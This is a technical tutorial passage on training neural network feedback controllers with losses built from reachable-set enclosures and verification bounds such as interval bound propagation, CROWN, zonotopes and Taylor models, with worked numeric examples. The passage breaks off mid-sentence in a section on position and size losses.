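# Training neural controllers with losses built from reachable sets and verification bounds

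## Neural controllers in a feedback loop and what it means to verify them

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a system over time. It receives the system's current state, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs an action, such as a steering command. Engineers train these controllers on data or in simulation, and the usual evidence that they work is good performance over many test runs. Formal verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that the controlled system meets a requirement from every starting state in a given set, including states that nobody simulated. Training and verification have mostly been separate stages. Certified training for control combines them by including the bounds a verifier computes in the loss used to train the network.

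### The closed loop

In discrete time a single equation describes the controlled system:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a short list of numbers. The function f is the dynamics, which determines the next state from the current state and action, and π is the controller. The controller and the system it steers form a *closed loop*, in which each state determines the next action and so the next state. We therefore learn little from judging the network on its own, because an output that looks harmless in one state can lead the system to states where later outputs do damage.

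*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) includes a lane-keeping task in which the state consists of the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, its angle to the lane, and its speed. The *unsafe region* is the set of states where the offset exceeds 0.7 in either direction, the angle exceeds π/4 (45 degrees) in either direction, or the speed exceeds 5. The *initial set* is a box with offsets between −0.5 and 0.5, angles between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, and speeds between 0 and 0.5. The *horizon*, which is the number of steps the proof has to cover, is 80, within driving episodes of 500 steps. The box contains infinitely many starting states, so test drives cannot cover them all.

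### Reachable sets and enclosures

Verification considers sets of states rather than single trajectories. The *reachable set* R(t) contains every state the loop can be in at step t, starting anywhere in the initial set. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define it recursively, with R(0) as the initial set and R(t+1) as the set of states the loop can reach from R(t) in one step. Given exact reachable sets, a safety proof would only require checking that none of them overlaps the unsafe region.

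The exact reachable sets of a nonlinear loop containing a neural network are generally infeasible to compute. Verifiers instead compute an *enclosure* E(t), a simpler set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the exact set R(t). If E(t) does not intersect the unsafe region, then R(t) does not either, which proves that the loop avoids that region at time t.

The drawback is *conservatism*, the amount by which the enclosure exceeds the true reachable set. Since the true set is unknown, researchers estimate conservatism by comparing the enclosure with dense sampling, which can only underestimate the set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) makes this comparison for a simulated ten-joint arm. After 100 steps, the enclosure allowed the arm's tip a vertical range of 1.23, while 100,000 sampled runs covered a range of 0.63. The true range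 lies between those figures, so the enclosure was at most about twice as wide as the true range.

What happens when the enclosure does touch the unsafe region? A toy version of the lane example shows why this settles nothing. Keep only the offset x, let the action u shift the car directly sideways, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and compare two controllers:

- Controller A applies u = −0.5x, which halves the offset at every step.
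- Controller B applies u = +0.5x, which enlarges the offset by half at every step.

Offsets start between −0.5 and 0.5, and the limit is 0.7. A crude verifier that bounds the action and the state separately finds, for both controllers, that u lies between −0.25 and 0.25 and that the next offset therefore lies between −0.75 and 0.75. Both enclosures overlap the unsafe region, but controller A never lets the offset exceed 0.5, while controller B moves a car from 0.5 to 0.75 in a single step. Bounding the state and action separately discards how the action depends on the state, which is the only difference between the two controllers. Everett and colleagues point to the same weakness in methods that apply the extreme actions from each state, since a real controller would not apply both extremes everywhere.

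The error also compounds if the crude verifier feeds each enclosure into the next step. Its bound grows by 50% per step and reaches about ±29 after ten steps, even though controller A has by then brought the true offset below 0.0005.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if it always settles the question. These definitions come from logic, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states them for the solvers that underlie exact verification. A verifier that works with enclosures is sound but incomplete. A program that always returned "unknown" would also be sound, so how useful a sound verifier is in practice depends on how tight its enclosures are.

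When the answer is "unknown", one can try falsification, which means searching for a concrete trajectory that breaks the limits. Finding one shows that the controller is unsafe, but an unsuccessful search does not prove it safe. One can also tighten the enclosure, for example by cutting the initial set into pieces and bounding each piece separately. Shen and Chou cut theirs into 512 pieces, which narrowed the vertical range of the arm's tip from 1.23 to 0.90 and took about seven times as long. Splitting helps most when the state has few components, because halving the range of every component of an n-component state makes 2^n pieces.

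### Three properties to prove

*Finite-horizon safety* requires the loop to stay out of the unsafe region at every step from 0 to T, from every state in the initial set. A verifier proves it by showing that none of the sets E(0), ..., E(T) intersects the unsafe region. Checking only E(T) is not enough, because a car can leave its lane and return to it by step T. The *verified horizon* is the number of steps for which the proof succeeds, and safety at later steps remains unproven.

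*Reach-avoid* also requires the loop to reach a goal region within a time limit, without entering an unsafe region on the way. In Everett and colleagues' version, the last enclosure must lie wholly inside the goal, and no enclosure may overlap the unsafe region at its step. The unsafe region may move, for example when it represents another vehicle. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the trajectory to enter the goal at some moment before the deadline.

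Proving that the system reaches the goal requires showing that the enclosure lies entirely inside it. If the enclosure only overlaps the goal, perhaps no trajectory arrives, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the enclosure includes but the system never reaches. Wang and colleagues train their controllers on a measure of overlap, so they search afterwards for a smaller initial set from which they can prove arrival.

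*Forward invariance* allows safety guarantees with no time limit. A set S is forward invariant if every state in S leads, in one step, to a state in S, so the loop never leaves S once it is inside. If S also avoids the unsafe region, every trajectory that enters S is safe from then on. An enclosure S computed at some step is forward invariant if the next enclosure, computed from S, fits inside it, because the next enclosure contains every state reachable from S in one step.

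*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) obtained such a set for a simulated unicycle, a vehicle with a position and a heading, when the enclosure at step 23 fitted inside the one at step 22. In one direction the set runs from about 8.4 to 13.9, while the goal region runs only from 11.5 to 12.5. This proves that the vehicle stays around its goal forever, but not that it stays inside the goal region.

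Wu and colleagues write that nearly all work on synthesising verifiably safe controllers aims for forward invariance, which has proved extremely hard to achieve for all but the simplest dynamics. They choose finite-horizon safety as a more practical target and concede that its guarantee is clearly weaker.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Most of the networks in this field use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. If we know which units are active, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can quickly decide whether a forbidden output is possible. But Katz and colleagues observe that a solver may have to split the problem into 2^n cases for a network with n ReLUs. They worked on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300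 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10^90 cases in the worst case. Their solver still proved several properties of those networks because it could leave many of the units out of the search.

Verification is still hard in the worst case, though. Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size and that most computer scientists expect none to exist. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They ask whether some permitted input produces an output in a specified set, which for a safety check would be the set of forbidden outputs. Their argument that the problem is in NP follows the reasoning above, using a list of active units as evidence that linear programming can check in polynomial time. They also showed that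 the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Using a shallower network therefore does not avoid the worst-case hardness, although the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped.

A feedback loop makes verification harder because the network acts again at every step. After two steps the state is x(2) = f(x(1), π(x(1))), where x(1) is itself the output of f and π. If the dynamics are also a ReLU network, as in the lane example of Wu and colleagues, then T steps of the loop amount to one ReLU network T times as deep, with the same weights in each repetition. Their car model has two layers of eight ReLUs, so 80 steps produce 160 layers and 1,280 ReLUs, not counting any in the controller.

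Enclosures of such a network take less computation than exact answers, but they loosen with depth when the computing budget stays the same. A verifier can bound the loop one step at a time or several steps together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that these bounds can be chained because an enclosure contains the true set, so anything soundly computed from it contains the true successors. The chained bounds remain sound over any number of steps, but they may become loose, as they did for controller A.

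### Training first and verifying afterwards

Engineers usually train a controller for performance, freeze it, and then try to verify it, an approach Wang and colleagues call design-then-verify. Verification can fail because the controller is unsafe from some state in the initial set, in which case no sound verifier can prove it safe. It can also fail because the verifier's enclosures are too loose to show that a safe controller is safe. In both cases the engineer sees an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe region. The usual response is to change some training settings and try again, with little idea of how the change will affect the proof. Shen and Chou describe this cycle of training, failed certification and retraining as costly.

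Wu and colleagues trained lane-keeping controllers with five existing safe reinforcement learning methods, which learn from sampled trajectories and penalise the violations that occur. Across ten million sampled starts, each controller stayed safe for a full 500-step episode in over 99.9% of cases. But the verifier could prove safety from the whole initial set for at most 7 steps for three of the controllers and 8 steps for the other two.

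Loose enclosures probably don't explain the whole shortfall. The percentages in that comparison are truncated, not rounded, so 99.9 means less than 100, and each controller did break a limit within 80 steps from at least a few starts. The verifier was right not to prove safety for those starts. A small unproved part of the initial set can also keep the verified horizon short. For one of the five controllers, the verifier proved 80-step safety on 99.8% of the pieces of the initial set, but the remaining 0.2% held its verified horizon at 7. We can't tell from these figures how much of the shortfall comes from unsafe behaviour and how much from looseness, since one bad state makes a whole piece unprovable.

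Chaudhury and colleagues give an example in which verification seems to fail only because the enclosure is loose. Their unicycle had to pass two obstacles on the way to a goal. With a simple affine controller, whose action is a weighted sum of the state's components plus a constant, all the sampled trajectories avoided both obstacles, but the enclosure overlapped one. A small neural network, trained with the same method on the same task, reached the goal in 24 steps, and its enclosures avoided both obstacles at every step.

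Another experiment compared two controllers that drove almost identically and differed only in how heavily the training loss had penalized large enclosures. The verifier's bounds were much tighter for the controller trained with the heavier penalty. The whole approach relies on this effect of the weights: two controllers with different weights can behave nearly the same but differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

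### Training against the verifier's bounds

If verifiability depends on the weights, training can search for weights that make the controller verifiable. At each update, the training program computes enclosures for the current controller, scores them (for example, by their size or their overlap with the unsafe region), and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Wang and colleagues had no differentiable formula for their verifier's output, so they perturbed the controller's parameters in both directions and reran the verifier to see which direction was better. Chaudhury and colleagues compute enclosures with a differentiable method, so they can get the gradient directly from the bounds.

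The trained controller still needs to be verified, because the loss only encourages the required property. Chaudhury and colleagues note that a controller trained on such soft penalties may not meet its specification. Training makes a proof more likely to succeed, including with a verifier fast enough to run during operation.

Network repair and certificate learning are easily confused with this line of work. Network repair takes a trained network with a known fault and retrains the parts responsible. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have applied it mostly to classifiers, generative models and policies with discrete actions. Certificate learning trains a separate function of the state, such as a Lyapunov function, and uses it to establish stability or safety. The function's value must fall along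 every trajectory, but training checks this only at sampled states, so the learned function must itself be verified.

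## Computing a reachable set that can be differentiated

A program stores an enclosure as a list of numbers. For a box, these are a lower and an upper limit on each component of the state. The program computes the limits from the initial set, the dynamics and the controller's weights θ. If we fix the initial set and the dynamics, the enclosure at step t depends only on the weights, so we can write it as E(t; θ). The calculation uses additions, multiplications, absolute values and maxima, plus any smooth functions in the dynamics, such as sines. Each of these has a derivative almost everywhere; |w|, for example, lacks one only at w = 0. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through every operation of a program, can therefore compute the derivative of each limit with respect to each weight.

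We still have to choose a number to differentiate. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), who describe the interval calculation library *immrax*, point out that the derivative of an interval is not directly well defined. One can instead differentiate a number computed from the interval, such as its upper limit minus its lower limit, or a training loss.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest enclosure of a network's outputs comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps only a lower and an upper number for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train image classifiers. For a linear layer, they describe each input range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The layer has a weight matrix W and a bias b, and its output ranges have

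centre: μ′ = Wμ + b

radius: r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The signs drop out of the radius because each input can deviate from its centre in either direction, and in the worst case every deviation pushes the output the same way.

Take a layer with two inputs, one output, W = (2, −1) and no bias. Let the inputs have centre (1, 0) and radius (0.1, 0.2). The output has centre 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it lies in [1.6, 2.4].

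The derivative of the output radius with respect to each weight is the sign of that weight times the radius of its input. In the example the gradient is (0.1, −0.2). One gradient step of size 1 to shrink the radius changes W to (1.9, −0.8) and reduces the output radius from 0.4 to 0.35. Both weights move towards zero, and the one on the more uncertain input moves twice as far. We can also differentiate a single limit. The gradient of the upper limit is (1.1, −0.2), which is the corner of the input box where the output reaches 2.4.

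Activation functions such as ReLU are even simpler. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of its input gives the limits of its output. The interval [1.6, 2.4] passes through unchanged. With a bias of −2, the interval would be [−0.4, 0.4] before the ReLU and [0, 0.4] after it, so a small change in the weights would affect only the upper limit. With a bias of −3, it would be [−1.4, −0.6] before and [0, 0] after, and a small change in the weights would not alter the output.

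Gowal and colleagues put the cost of IBP at about two ordinary passes through the network. It pays for this speed in conservatism, which we can see by writing controller A from the lane example as a small ReLU network:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

This is the same controller as u = −0.5x. For offsets x between −0.5 and 0.5, IBP puts both ReLU outputs in [0, 0.5]. IBP therefore gives the same interval for the next offset as the crude verifier, [−0.75, 0.75], while the true range is [−0.25, 0.25].

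### Linear bounds with CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each output above and below by linear functions of the input. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero is already linear over that range. The difficulty comes from *unstable* ReLUs, whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. CROWN encloses the bent graph of an unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

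- The upper line is u/(u − l) × (z − l), which joins the two ends of the graph.
- The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The procedure then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. To get an upper bound, replace each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
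3. The result is a linear function of the layer before. Repeat until only the network's input remains.
4. Evaluate the final linear function over the input box. If its coefficients are a and its constant is c, and the box has centre x₀ and radius ε, the maximum is a·x₀ + |a|·ε + c.

Step 4 applies the IBP formula only once, at the end, so terms with opposite signs can cancel first. CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It can compute them by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network, which makes the computation grow faster than linearly with depth.

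For controller A, we want an upper limit on x + u. ReLU(x) has the coefficient −0.5, so it takes its lower line αx. ReLU(−x) has the coefficient +0.5 and takes its upper line, 0.25 − 0.5x. Together these give

x + u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.125

whose largest value, at x = 0.5, is 0.5 − 0.25α. With α = 0 the limit is 0.5. With α = 1 it is 0.25, which is the true limit. The lower limit follows by symmetry. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so we can choose α for tightness alone.

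The formula 0.5 − 0.25α also has a derivative with respect to α, so we can search for the best α by gradient steps. This method is called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which applies it to electricity grids, writes it as maximising a lower bound over all the α values at once. Zhang and colleagues had earlier picked each neuron's slope with a fixed rule. Being able to choose the slopes improved their certified bounds by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an older method that requires the upper and lower lines of each ReLU to be parallel.

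Everett and colleagues carry out the same calculation for controllers of any size when the dynamics are linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c. They substitute CROWN's linear bounds on u into the dynamics, so each limit on the next state is the maximum or minimum of a single linear function of the current state. This combines the effects of A and the controller before taking the maximum or minimum. After splitting the initial set into pieces, they reported bounds a tenth as conservative as those of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, computed in half the time.

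### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Unlike a box, a zonotope can express a relation between two components of the state, for example that cars far to the left are also angled to the right. It is the set of points c + Gz, where c is the centre, G is a matrix of generators, and the coefficients in z range independently between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps c to Wc + b and G to WG, with no approximation. The box from the IBP example has generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2), and multiplying by W = (2, −1) gives the single row (0.2, −0.2). The radius of the output is the sum of the absolute values, 0.4, which is the same as with IBP. The zonotope bound can be tighter when two quantities that share the same z are added later, because their generators can cancel.

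An unstable ReLU needs an approximation here too. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the variant in which the upper and lower lines have the same slope. The region between two parallel lines is a linear function plus a bounded error, which a zonotope can represent with one extra generator. For controller A this gives u = −0.5x ± 0.125. The next offset is then 0.5x ± 0.125, which lies in [−0.375, 0.375]. This interval is half as wide as the IBP result but wider than CROWN's with the best α.

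The extra generators accumulate. A controller with 64 unstable ReLUs would add 64 generators at every step, or 5,120 after 80 steps. Programs therefore apply *order reduction* from time to time, replacing many short generators with a small box around them.

A Taylor model, which is a polynomial in z plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error, also handles nonlinear dynamics. Suppose the dynamics square a speed of 1 + 0.1z, where z lies in [-1, 1]. The exact square is 1 + 0.2z + 0.01z². To keep only linear terms, we replace 0.01z² with the interval [0, 0.01] and get 1 + 0.2z + [0, 0.01]. A Taylor model of degree one is a zonotope plus a box. A Taylor model's coefficients and interval limits come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so they have gradients in the same way as the IBP limits.

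*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) lists three methods for training networks, one each using zonotopes, constrained zonotopes (zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations) and intervals. It describes reachability as still relatively underexplored in training compared with verification.

### One step at a time, or many steps at once

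A controller acts repeatedly, so these bounds must be chained. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares two ways to do this. A *recursive* analysis encloses the state after one step, then repeats using that enclosure as the new initial set. A *one-shot* analysis connects t copies of the loop into a single deep network and bounds its output from the original initial set.

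IBP gives the same bounds whether the analysis is recursive or one-shot, because it reduces everything to a box at every layer. For CROWN the difference can be large. Suppose the closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. Enclosing the rotated box in an axis-aligned box multiplies the radius by about 1.41 each time. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the recursive enclosure is 16 times too wide. A one-shot analysis multiplies the eight rotations together, which gives the identity, so it returns the initial box exactly.

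Chen and colleagues proved that one-shot bounds are at least as tight for separable verifiers, whose constraints don't couple different layers. This class includes mixed-integer programming, linear programming and backward methods such as CROWN. Each of these verifiers implicitly minimises a quantity over all assignments of neuron values that satisfy its constraints. The recursive analysis lets the intermediate state be any point of its enclosure, including points that no permitted earlier assignment produces. Every assignment allowed in the one-shot problem is therefore also allowed in the recursive problem, so the recursive minimum is the same or lower, and the bound the same or looser.

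Their proof doesn't cover *forward* linear bound propagation, which carries linear functions from the input towards the output and fixes each ReLU's bounding lines regardless of the later layers. Chen and colleagues found a counterexample with this method on a ReLU model of a two-dimensional oscillator, where the one-shot enclosure over two steps was looser than the recursive one.

Tighter bounds take more time and memory. Bounding step t in one shot requires substituting backwards through t copies of the loop. If substituting through one copy is one unit of work, bounding every step up to T takes 1 + 2 + ... + T units, compared with T units for the recursive analysis. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* uses an intermediate scheme, which unrolls m steps, encloses the result in a set, and starts again from that set. It also computes bounds for steps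 1 to m − 1 of each block, because a safety proof has to cover every time step. The counts for a horizon of 80 steps are as follows.

| Scheme | Where the program draws a new enclosure | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | After every step | 80 |
| Blocks of 10 steps | After every tenth step | 440 |
| One-shot | Never | 3,240 |

Training needs more memory because automatic differentiation, in its usual reverse mode, stores the intermediate values of the whole calculation until the backward pass has used them. Computing one-shot bounds over a long horizon can therefore run out of GPU memory before it becomes too slow. A program can avoid much of the conservatism with the same amount of computation as the recursive method if it passes a linear function of the initial state from one step to the next instead of a box. In the rotation example, this gives the exact answer.

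### Continuous time: interval embedding systems

Physical models are usually differential equations, dx/dt = f(x), whose state changes continuously instead of in steps. For these, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*, use an *embedding system*, a differential equation with twice as many variables whose state consists of the lower and upper limits of a box. At every moment, a single trajectory of the embedding system gives a box that contains the current state of every trajectory of the original system that started in the initial box.

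A trajectory can leave an interval only by crossing one of its ends, so each limit only has to move at the velocity found at that limit. Consider dx/dt = −x, with x starting in the interval [−1, 1]. The velocity is −1 at the upper end and +1 at the lower end, so both ends move inwards, and after three time units the interval has shrunk to 5% of its initial width, as the true set does. If the lower limit instead moved at the lowest velocity anywhere in the interval and the upper limit at the highest, the interval would widen exponentially, to about 20 times its initial width over the same time. In more dimensions, the embedding system bounds the velocity of each limit over the matching face of the box.

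Jafarpour and colleagues include a neural controller by taking bounds on its outputs from an existing network verifier and inserting them into the embedding system. As in discrete time, how the bounds are inserted affects how tight the result is. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares two versions. The first separates the positive and negative effects of the plant and the controller before combining them, and the second adds the plant's and the controller's effects together first. If a car's sideways speed affects its angle with coefficient +1 through the physics and −1 through the controller, both effects widen the box in the first version but cancel in the second.

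The immrax library automates these constructions in JAX, a Python framework that compiles numerical programs for graphics processors and differentiates them. Its simplest transformation replaces each basic operation in a function with an interval version. Others bound the function's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, and multiply that by the deviation from a centre point. Neither approach is always tighter. For a small test function with two outputs, Harapanahalli and colleagues obtained [0, 0.04] for the first output by plain interval arithmetic and [−0.08, 0.08] by the basic Jacobian method. The Jacobian form is still useful in a closed loop because the program can add the controller's gain to the dynamics before multiplying by the uncertain state.

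One test of the gradients used a pendulum that had to swing up to within 5 degrees of vertical and stay there, despite a disturbance of up to 2% on its motor torque. The controller was a planned sequence of torques plus a linear feedback term with two gains, with no neural network. An optimiser adjusted the torques and gains using derivatives of the embedding trajectory, with a penalty on the width of the box at every step. It met the constraints to within about 0.00014 after 100 iterations, which took 2.6 seconds, plus 148 seconds of setup and compilation. GPUs help most when the program splits the initial set. For a vehicle with a neural controller, bounding 1,296 pieces took 0.2 seconds on a GPU and 11 seconds on a CPU, although a single piece was faster on the CPU.

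The resulting boxes are not quite mathematically guaranteed to contain every reachable state. The theorem behind embedding systems applies to their exact solution, but the library integrates them numerically in small time steps. Harapanahalli and colleagues note in a footnote that the library also doesn't bound floating-point rounding errors.

They left the certified training of neural controllers for future work, and *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) does this for forward invariance. If the embedding system's velocities point inwards on every face, no trajectory can leave the set. One evaluation of the embedding system is therefore enough for the certificate, so training doesn't have to differentiate through a long trajectory. The paper reports better running times than sampling-based approaches but names the method's excessive conservatism as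 the problem to address next.

### Taylor models in DiffReach

Shen and Chou's engine, DiffReach, which they presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, handles discrete and continuous time with Taylor models, also in JAX. Ordinary Taylor-model software adds polynomial terms as it needs them. Graphics processors work best on arrays whose size never changes, so Shen and Chou fix the form in advance:

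x = c + Az + I

Here c is a vector, A a matrix and I an interval. The vector z holds one coefficient for each state component, plus time. An optional term, Bτz, multiplies the same coefficients by τ, the time elapsed in the current step. For a state with 72 components, A has 5,256 entries, while a full set of quadratic terms would need 194,472.

To advance a differential equation over a short time h, the engine uses Picard iteration. It guesses a trajectory, inserts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and integrates to get a better guess. For dx/dt = −x with starting point x₀, the constant guess x₀ becomes x₀ − x₀τ after one round. This polynomial isn't the exact solution, so the engine must find an interval I that covers the error:

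1. Propose an interval I₀ for the error.
2. Run one more round of Picard iteration on the polynomial plus I₀.
3. Subtract the polynomial. What remains is a new interval I₁.
4. If I₁ fits inside I₀, the enclosure is valid, and further rounds can shrink it. If not, enlarge I₀ and try again.

Let x₀ lie between −1 and 1 and let h = 0.1. Then I₀ = ±i gives I₁ = ±(0.005 + 0.1i). A proposal of ±0.001 fails because it gives ±0.0051, which is wider. A proposal of ±0.01 gives ±0.006, which fits inside it, and more rounds shrink the interval towards ±0.0056. The true error is at most 0.0048. The test in step 4 works because an iteration that maps a set of candidate trajectories into itself must have its solution in that set. The enclosure includes the error from discretising time, which the numerical integration in immrax leaves out.

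For neural networks, the engine uses the fact that c + Az + I is equivalent to a pair of parallel linear bounds, one with constant c plus the lower end of I and the other with c plus the upper end. If CROWN must use the same slope for its upper and lower bounds, its output is therefore already a Taylor model. The incoming state is also a Taylor model, x = c + Az + r, so the engine runs CROWN with z and the error r as separate inputs. It keeps the dependence on z and puts the contribution of r into the new interval. Shen and Chou say that earlier tools combining Taylor models with CROWN typically converted the state to plain intervals between the two, and so lost the relations among state components at every control step.

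The shared slope has a price. Controller A with parallel lines gave ±0.375, against ±0.25 for CROWN with freely chosen slopes.

In continuous time, the engine bounds the controller's action at the start of each control interval, holds that action constant, and advances the dynamics in several smaller steps. In discrete time, it applies CROWN to one step at a time and passes each resulting Taylor model to the next step, so it keeps a linear function of the initial state.

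Shen and Chou compared the discrete-time version of DiffReach with CROWN applied jointly to the whole horizon, using 128 random initial sets and ten steps. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, and CROWN's sets were slightly tighter. The test used a neural dynamics model with random weights and no controller. The speedup comes from not substituting back through all the earlier steps, so it should carry over to closed loops. It's less clear whether DiffReach's sets would stay nearly as tight as CROWN's over hundreds of steps or with a trained controller.

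The continuous-time comparison used the equations of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The immrax library was slightly faster but gave much looser reachable sets, and in up to 95% of cases numerical overflow made the volume infinite. Cutting each initial set into 64 pieces still left the reachable sets very loose. Shen and Chou averaged the volumes over the finite cases only, which excludes immrax's worst results, so the averages probably understate how much looser its sets were.

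They also measured two ways of tightening a set after computing it. The baseline set had a volume of 91.94 and took 2.1 milliseconds to compute. Cutting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume to 27.56 in 4.8 milliseconds, because the processor handled the pieces in parallel. Twenty iterations of gradient-based refinement reduced it to 18.18 but took 108 milliseconds, about 50 times as long as the baseline. Splitting gives most of the improvement for little extra time, at least when a few pieces are enough. In the planner that Shen and Chou built on the engine, gradient steps adjust the robot's planned actions, so the smaller set there may partly reflect a different motion as well as a tighter bound.

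The engine also ran on a simulated group of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state components. Over 100 steps, its enclosure of the position components was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 sampled runs. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 components.

### Where the gradients fail

Kinks cause little trouble. The function |w| has no derivative at w = 0, but training rarely lands exactly there, and if it does, software picks a value from the permitted range. Jumps are worse because a small change in the weights then moves the bound by a finite amount that the gradient does not include. CROWN implementations often set α to 1 when u exceeds −l and to 0 otherwise. In controller A, u equals −l, so even a tiny change in the initial interval can switch α and move the limit on the next offset between 0.5 and 0.25. Optimising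 α by gradient steps, or fixing it during an update, removes this jump.

Order reduction has the same problem. The program usually sorts the generators by length and replaces the shortest ones with a box that encloses them. When two generators have nearly the same length, a tiny change in a weight can switch which one goes into the box, making the enclosure jump.

Splitting the initial set causes other problems. If the loss depends on the worst piece, only that piece contributes a gradient, and an update that improves it may make another piece the worst. If the program also uses the current bounds to decide where to split, the splits change during training, and the gradient doesn't account for those changes. Splitting evenly into a fixed number of pieces avoids the second problem, but some of the splits are unnecessary and add computation.

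JAX cannot apply reverse-mode differentiation to a validation loop whose number of rounds depends on the data, such as the search for a valid I₀. One can instead run a fixed number of refinement rounds and differentiate through those. In the example with dx/dt = −x, each round multiplies the influence of the initial proposal by 0.1, so after a few rounds the interval depends almost entirely on the dynamics, and its gradient is informative. The validity check still needs a yes-or-no test, and there is no usable gradient if the proposal never becomes valid or a bound overflows to infinity.

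Some verifiers are external programs that don't provide gradients, so Wang and colleagues used finite differences for these. A poor gradient can slow training or send it in a bad direction, but it doesn't affect soundness, because the final proof uses only the bound.

The gradient of a loose bound can also point the wrong way, even when it is computed exactly. Suppose controller A has an adjustable gain k between 0 and 1, so that u = −kx. The true radius of the next offset is 0.5 − 0.5k, so a stronger controller gives a smaller reachable set. With parallel lines the computed radius is 0.5 − 0.25k, and its gradient has the right sign but half the true size. IBP gives 0.5 + 0.5k, so an optimiser that minimises this radius will reduce k to 0 and turn the controller off.

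## Turning a reachable set into a training loss

Training needs one number to minimise, but a chain of boxes has a lower limit lb and an upper limit ub for every component of the state at every step. The *bound loss* is the part of the training loss that the program computes from these limits. It is usually a weighted sum:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + ...

Each term in the loss measures one property of the boxes, such as how far they extend into an unsafe region, and is usually summed over all the steps. The weights on the terms determine how much each property counts relative to the others.

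### Overlap with an unsafe region

Suppose the unsafe region covers the interval [a, b] of one state component. A simple score for the enclosure [lb, ub] is

max(ub − a, 0) × max(b − lb, 0)

The first factor is positive if the enclosure extends above the bottom of the unsafe interval, and the second if it starts below the top. Both are positive only when the two intervals overlap, so a score of zero proves that the loop stays out of the region at that step or at most touches its edge. If the unsafe region is a box in several components, we multiply the factors for all components, because two boxes overlap only if they overlap in every component. A region with one open end, such as all offsets above 0.7, needs only the first factor.

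Chaudhury and colleagues use the size of the overlap as the score. In each component, the overlap has length min(ub, b) − max(lb, a), or zero if that is negative, and the program multiplies these lengths to get an area or a volume. The same enclosures count as safe under both scores, but the gradients differ. The table compares the scores for a car that must avoid a pothole between the offsets 0.7 and 1.0. Each pair of derivatives gives the change in the score per unit change in lb and in ub.

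| Enclosure | Product score | Its derivatives | Overlap length | Its derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.5], clear of the pothole | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| [0.5, 0.8], partly over it | 0.05 | −0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0, 1 |
| [0.75, 0.85], inside it | 0.0375 | −0.15, 0.25 | 0.1 | −1, 1 |
| [0.5, 1.1], covering it | 0.2 | −0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0, 0 |

When the enclosure covers the pothole, small changes to its limits leave the overlap length at 0.3, so the gradient is zero even though the proof has failed badly. When the enclosure lies inside the pothole, minimizing the overlap length shrinks the enclosure but does not move it. Minimizing the product score lowers the upper limit and raises the lower one whenever the two intervals overlap. It also moves the enclosure's centre away from the middle of the unsafe interval, unless the two centres coincide.

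Both scores are flat once the intervals are disjoint, so a clearance of 0.001 scores the same as a clearance of 1. Either clearance is enough for the proof at that step, but another term in the loss can move the enclosure until the intervals almost touch, and the next update may make them overlap.

### Position and size

Chaudhury and colleagues draw the loop towards a goal point x_g by penalising the distance from the centre of each box:

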